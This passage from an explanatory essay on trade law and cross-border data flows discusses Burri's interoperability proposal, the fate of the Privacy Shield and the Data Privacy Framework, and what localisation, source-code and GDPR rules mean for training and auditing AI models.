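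Those laws soon illustrated her point. In addition to the 2024 act on data brokers, Department of Justice rules in force since April 2025 prohibit or restrict deals that give "countries of concern" access to large quantities of sensitive data about Americans, including health data. Rangel and colleagues point out that a USMCA-style commitment at the WTO would have exposed these measures to challenge. The United States would then have had to defend a restriction on data exports as an exception to a trade rule, as the EU has done for years.

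The American withdrawal allowed the WTO talks to proceed without addressing free data flows. The negotiators' text of July 2024 contains no free-flow commitment, but it includes a privacy exception with the same condition about transfer instruments as the EU–UK agreement. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs covers measures affecting trade by electronic means but excludes government procurement. The United States and several other participants had reservations about the 2024 text, and Rangel and colleagues describe its legal status as uncertain.

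The United States still seeks some commitments to free data flows, but its recent "reciprocal trade" agreements with Malaysia, Cambodia and Taiwan require only the partner to allow data transfers. Malaysia must ensure transfers "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections", while Cambodia's clause omits the reference to protections. Taiwan accepted a similar duty in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Chinese Taipei signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

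Some partners have gone further and agreed to treat American privacy protection as adequate. Indonesia did so in a framework the White House published in July 2025, and Argentina did the same that November. This recognition was part of a bargain over tariffs, unlike an EU adequacy decision.

Argentina's promise could also create problems for it with the EU. Argentina holds an EU adequacy decision, and the Commission considers a country's rules on onward data transfers when assessing adequacy. The EU recognises American companies only if they join the Data Privacy Framework.

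### Should free-flow commitments be binding?

Rangel and colleagues object to the USMCA model for three reasons. It prohibits restrictions on transfers in general, it applies even when a company sends data to a country outside the agreement, and its exception relies on WTO language that has rarely saved a challenged measure. By their count, 162 of 193 countries have data protection laws, and about 75 per cent of countries put conditions on data exports. If the USMCA rule applied worldwide, all those conditions would need an exception to be allowed. They also cite a Swedish law that requires companies to keep a copy of their accounts in Sweden. The law doesn't restrict other copies, but they argue that most treaty bans on data localisation would cover it.

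This is a good argument against such a broad rule, but the exceptions' record in past disputes supports it less well because those disputes were not about privacy. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* has three authors, two of whom work for an American group that campaigns against corporate monopolies, and it describes free-flow commitments almost entirely as a project of large technology companies.

Smaller businesses also depend on cross-border data. Maciel (2026), in *Data and Digital Trade Law*, notes that payments, supply chains and services such as education need it. She also doubts that keeping servers at home is enough to build a domestic digital industry. A binding commitment lets an exporter invest in a foreign market with some confidence that the government will not later demand a local data centre. A self-judging exception removes much of that confidence, because the government can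 change its mind without persuading anyone else.

The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC, 2025), which supports binding rules, recommends strengthening the CPTPP's data-flow rules with clearer provisions on localisation and privacy, so that members apply them consistently. This would reduce the uncertainty that Burri identified in the phrase "legitimate public policy objective".

The two sides also disagree about the scale of the problem. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from large technology companies, counted 144 restrictions on data flows in 62 countries in 2021. Rangel and colleagues reply that governments adopted 769 potentially restrictive measures on iron and steel between 2009 and 2021, and that exports of those products still grew. The comparison shows that trade can continue despite many barriers, but not what the barriers cost.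 Steel prices were also unusually high in 2021, which inflated the value of exports.

Binding commitments on data flows are easiest to justify when a government requires local storage for commercial reasons, and hardest when it sets privacy conditions that foreign companies can meet. The EU–New Zealand agreement separates these cases better than the USMCA does, because it prohibits specific forms of localisation and protects privacy rules from challenge. But a government can describe a commercial measure as a privacy safeguard, and the agreement gives a dispute panel little basis for asking whether a milder rule would have protected patients just as well.

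## What does Burri propose, and what do these rules mean for AI?

At the end of her 2021 article, Burri looks for a better approach than exceptions. An exception matters only after one state has restricted data and another has complained, and Burri doubts that slow, case-by-case litigation can keep up with the digital economy. Companies also can't rely on an exception until a tribunal has applied it to privacy. The OECD and APEC principles give governments some common ground in advance, but she sees no adequate answer to who would supervise and enforce them.

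A single privacy standard would remove the source of the conflict. In 2000 Joel Reidenberg, an American law professor, proposed a General Agreement on Information Privacy modelled on the WTO. Burri considers this unrealistic while WTO members make so little progress on electronic commerce and the EU, the United States and China remain far apart. She also cites a warning from Stephen Schulhofer, another American legal scholar, that a global accord might favour security services and so weaken privacy worldwide.

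Burri prefers interoperability mechanisms, which let data move between countries with different privacy laws through recognised safeguards and oversight. She thinks these suit an economy built on data better than "a multitude of carve-outs and exceptions". Her main example is the Privacy Shield, which covered transfers of personal data from the EU to American companies between 2016 and 2020.

### How the Privacy Shield worked

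The Shield replaced Safe Harbour, a scheme from 2000 under which American companies voluntarily promised to follow a set of privacy principles. Companies still certified themselves each year under the Shield, but its principles were stricter and more detailed. A company had to tell people how it used their data, let them see it, keep it secure, and take responsibility when passing it on. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced these promises.

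A European who believed an American company had misused her data could complain to the company and then to an independent body the company had chosen in advance. If the dispute concerned employees' records, the company had to cooperate with European data protection authorities. Complaints about American intelligence agencies went to an Ombudsperson, who was supposed to be independent of those agencies. Congress also passed the Judicial Redress Act of 2015, which gave EU citizens some of the court remedies that Americans have under the Privacy Act.

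Burri calls the Shield "ingenious" because it connected the EU's strict system to the much looser American one. American companies did not need a costly presence in the EU, and US regulators checked whether they met the European standard. She concedes that the scheme was not binding or enforceable enough. She suggests putting something like it into a treaty, which would give companies more legal certainty. Governments could try this in free trade agreements first and later extend it to larger groups of countries. She doesn't think this would weaken the sovereign state, because she sees cooperation as a logical response to interdependence.

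### Could a treaty have saved the Shield?

Burri recommended the Privacy Shield as a model the year after the EU's Court of Justice struck it down. The Court had already struck down Safe Harbour in 2015, in the first case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. It objected that Safe Harbour bound companies but not American authorities, that security requirements overrode it without limit, and that Europeans had no legal remedy. In *Schrems II*, the Court found that the Shield had not fixed these problems. American law still gave surveillance priority without keeping it proportionate, and the Ombudsperson was not an adequate remedy.

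The Commission had approved the Shield in three successive reviews, so its collapse left companies exposed to legal action. Schrems's organisation, noyb, filed more than 100 complaints against European websites that used code from Facebook or Google. The Irish regulator sent Facebook a preliminary order to stop transferring data to the United States, and Facebook threatened to leave the EU market.

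Burri replies that the Shield had working supervision and remedies, and that the two sides were already negotiating an improved version. This is a fair defence of the commercial half of the scheme, but the Court's main objection was to American surveillance. Burri acknowledges in a footnote that a treaty could outrank the GDPR but would still have to comply with the EU Charter, on which the Court relied in both *Schrems* judgments. A treaty would therefore have helped only if the United States had also accepted in it tighter limits on surveillance and a stronger remedy.

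### The third attempt

In July 2023 the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for American companies that join the new EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The Biden administration had replaced the Ombudsperson with a Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The court is part of the executive branch and was created by executive order, so a president could change it without Congress.

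Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. He sits on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity, as Allioui notes in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (2025). The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

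Latombe appealed on 31 October. The official notice, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), sets out what he disputes:

- The General Court accepted that the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges make them independent enough.
- It held that those safeguards matter more than the type of legal instrument that created the Review Court.
- It held that intelligence agencies do not need prior approval to collect data in bulk if judges can review the decision afterwards.
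- It accepted the president's power to update the permitted aims of bulk collection, which Latombe says can happen in secret.

The General Court's judgment is the first real success in court for Burri's model, but in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, Nash (2025) still considered the framework politically fragile and untested at the Court of Justice. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the appeal was pending in November 2026, when more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework.

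A second threat to the framework came in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners without cause. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb points out that EU law requires independent oversight of data protection and counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge.

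Officials on both sides are confident that the framework will survive. Duball quotes the American official who runs it, who says FTC commissioners remain "fully able and obligated" to enforce the law. A European Commission official added that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Burri praised the Shield partly for its supervision by domestic regulators. Her proposed treaty could give the Review Court a firmer legal basis than an executive order does, but it could not restore the FTC's independence if the US constitution forbids it.

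### A global agreement instead

Chander and Schwartz (2023), in *Privacy and/or Trade*, expect current efforts to reconcile privacy and trade to fail. They found that more than sixty countries outside the EU now also assess whether foreign privacy laws are adequate. These countries apply the test differently, which favours the largest companies because they can afford to work through the rules of each country.

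Bilateral schemes like the Privacy Shield have a practical weakness, because each one covers only a single pair of partners. If sixty countries each negotiated one with every other, they would need 1,770 schemes. Burri anticipates this problem when she suggests extending the model to groups of countries, but she does not explain how a group would agree on a standard.

Chander and Schwartz propose a Global Agreement on Privacy. Privacy experts from outside the trade system would write its rules, and the trade system would enforce them. The WTO's food safety rules already work in a similar way, by referring to standards that a separate international body adopts. The proposal would give companies one set of rules and would keep trade negotiators from writing them, but it faces the obstacle that led Burri to reject Reidenberg's plan. Governments would have to accept common rules, and the EU could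 not accept any that protected privacy less than its Charter requires.

Burri describes privacy and trade law as developing independently, whereas Chander and Schwartz write that they "developed together". If trade concerns helped shape privacy law from the start, a joint agreement would depart less from past practice than Burri's account implies.

### Burri's later work

Burri has since studied digital economy agreements, which cover only digital trade and often mix binding rules with promises to cooperate. In *Digital Economy Agreements*, Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer (2025) count ten concluded by November 2025, six of them in force. Singapore has joined six of the ten and replaced the United States as the leading rule-maker. Because these treaties leave out other sectors, negotiators don't have to trade digital rules for concessions elsewhere, such as a larger sugar quota.

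The most influential of these agreements is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. It has sixteen modules, and other countries can join the whole agreement or copy individual modules into their own treaties. South Korea joined in 2024. One module deals with AI, but it only commits members to promote ethical governance frameworks and to seek to follow principles such as transparency, fairness and explainability.

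These agreements supplement exceptions but do not replace them. The 2020 agreement repeats the CPTPP's rules on data flows and localisation, and members have been able to bring disputes about those rules since March 2024, so a government that restricts transfers would still need an exception. Burri and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether the agreements have any real effect or reduce the fragmentation of digital trade law.

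In her 2025 article *Human Rights Implications of Digital Trade Law*, Burri finds provisions on data protection in 158 of 465 trade agreements, of which only 59 are binding. In her view, only the EU has ensured that its trade treaties do not hinder the protection of its citizens' data. She also doubts that adequacy decisions are as secure as they look. Only those for the American schemes have yet been challenged in court, and she thinks some of the others might fail if activists challenged them. This weakens the case for her own remedy, since the same judges could review any mechanism that lets data leave the EU.

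Japan offers a working example of interoperability. It has an EU adequacy decision and is a leading supporter of the certification scheme that began in APEC. To reconcile the two, Japanese law prevents companies from using that scheme to send Europeans' data on to other countries. This lets Japan belong to both systems, but its companies have to know which data came from the EU.

### Does AI depend on cross-border data?

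The 2021 article makes two brief claims about AI. Burri writes that AI is "highly dependent on data inputs", so disputes over data flows affect its future. She also suggests that the EU's strict, unilateral approach may harm its economy and its capacity to innovate in AI.

Developers need large amounts of data, but they do not necessarily need to move personal data across a border. They can train a model in a European data centre or use data that is not personal. Restrictions on transfers can make training more expensive, particularly for a company whose computers and engineers are elsewhere. They can also leave a model with less data about the people who will use it.

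The claim about innovation is harder to assess, and Burri gives no estimate of the loss. The GDPR has not stopped companies from training on Europeans' data. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German article on the planned reform, developers already often justify this by their "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data, although lawyers dispute this. This suggests that the GDPR burdens developers more through legal uncertainty than through outright prohibition. In *AI* (2026), noyb, which campaigns for strict privacy rules, argues that Europe is struggling because most EU companies lack the data and capital to compete with American ones. If it is right, looser rules would do little for European developers.

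### Chats from Germany, training in Singapore

An example shows what these rules would mean for training a particular model, a case to which Burri does not apply them. Suppose a developer in Singapore offers a chatbot in Germany through a German subsidiary. The subsidiary collects users' conversations, the parent company trains a new model on them in Singapore, and the group sells access to that model in Germany. The EU's 2025 digital trade agreement with Singapore covers data flows, but the EU has not adopted an adequacy decision for Singapore.

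| Step | What the GDPR requires | What the trade agreement changes |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the chats in Germany | A legal ground, a stated purpose, and no more data than the purpose needs | Nothing |
| Sending them to Singapore | A transfer tool, such as standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules | The EU may not simply require the data to stay at home, but it can keep its privacy rules on transfers |
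| Training the model | A legal ground for this use, and respect for users' rights, including the right to object | Nothing |
| Selling access in Germany | The same duties for personal data that customers enter or the model reproduces | The EU may not generally make local servers a condition of doing business |

A free-flow commitment covers only the movement of data across the border and does not give a company permission to use the data. If the subsidiary had no legal ground for using the chats to train a model, the training would be unlawful whether it took place in Munich or Singapore. Even if a trade ruling went against the EU's transfer rules, the subsidiary would still need a legal ground for the training.

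### Servers and source code

Bans on data localisation have a more direct effect on AI, because they let a developer choose where to train and run its models. A CPTPP member cannot ordinarily require a foreign AI company to keep users' conversations on domestic servers. But government data is excluded, so a health ministry that buys an AI system can still insist that patients' records stay in the country. According to Burri's 2025 article, the EU–Singapore agreement also lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the aims that can justify restricting data flows.

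Many agreements also restrict governments' access to source code. Software companies wanted protection from governments, especially China's, that might demand their technology in return for market access. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP therefore forbids members to require access to source code as a condition for importing, selling or using foreign software, but it covers only mass-market products. The USMCA extends the ban to algorithms, which it defines broadly as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem.

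These clauses could obstruct some audits of AI systems. If Canada demanded to inspect the code of every foreign hiring tool for bias before it could be sold, the demand would conflict with both treaties. The USMCA lets a regulator or court obtain code for a specific investigation, so Canada could act on a complaint about one tool, but routine inspection before sale would be much harder to justify. The EU–UK agreement leaves more room because it allows demands from courts, competition authorities and online safety regulators, and lets governments rely on the general exceptions when they certify products.

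The obstacle is smaller for modern AI than the wording of the clauses suggests. A trained model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and the source code reveals little about them. An auditor can learn more by giving the hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. A ban on demanding source code does not prevent a government from requiring such a test. A demand for the weights would be a harder case, because a developer could argue that they form part of an algorithm.

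### The EU's plan to ease AI training

The EU may soon make it easier to use personal data to train AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws. EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick, they want a new Article 88bis to state that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent.

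People would keep their right to object, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The member states rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. They added safeguards that would allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

Schrems calls the plan "digital expropriation". A company that relies on legitimate interest normally has to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, and noyb argues that the new article would decide this in the company's favour whenever AI is involved. The article would cover people who never used the company's products and messages they wrote decades ago. noyb adds that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the reform might change their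 practice less than noyb fears, but it would make that practice much harder to challenge.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can Parliament and the member states negotiate. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, although the German objections Rudl describes mostly concern cookie banners.

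Article 88bis would give the Singapore developer a firmer legal basis for training on its German users' chats. The subsidiary would still need standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules to send those chats to Singapore.
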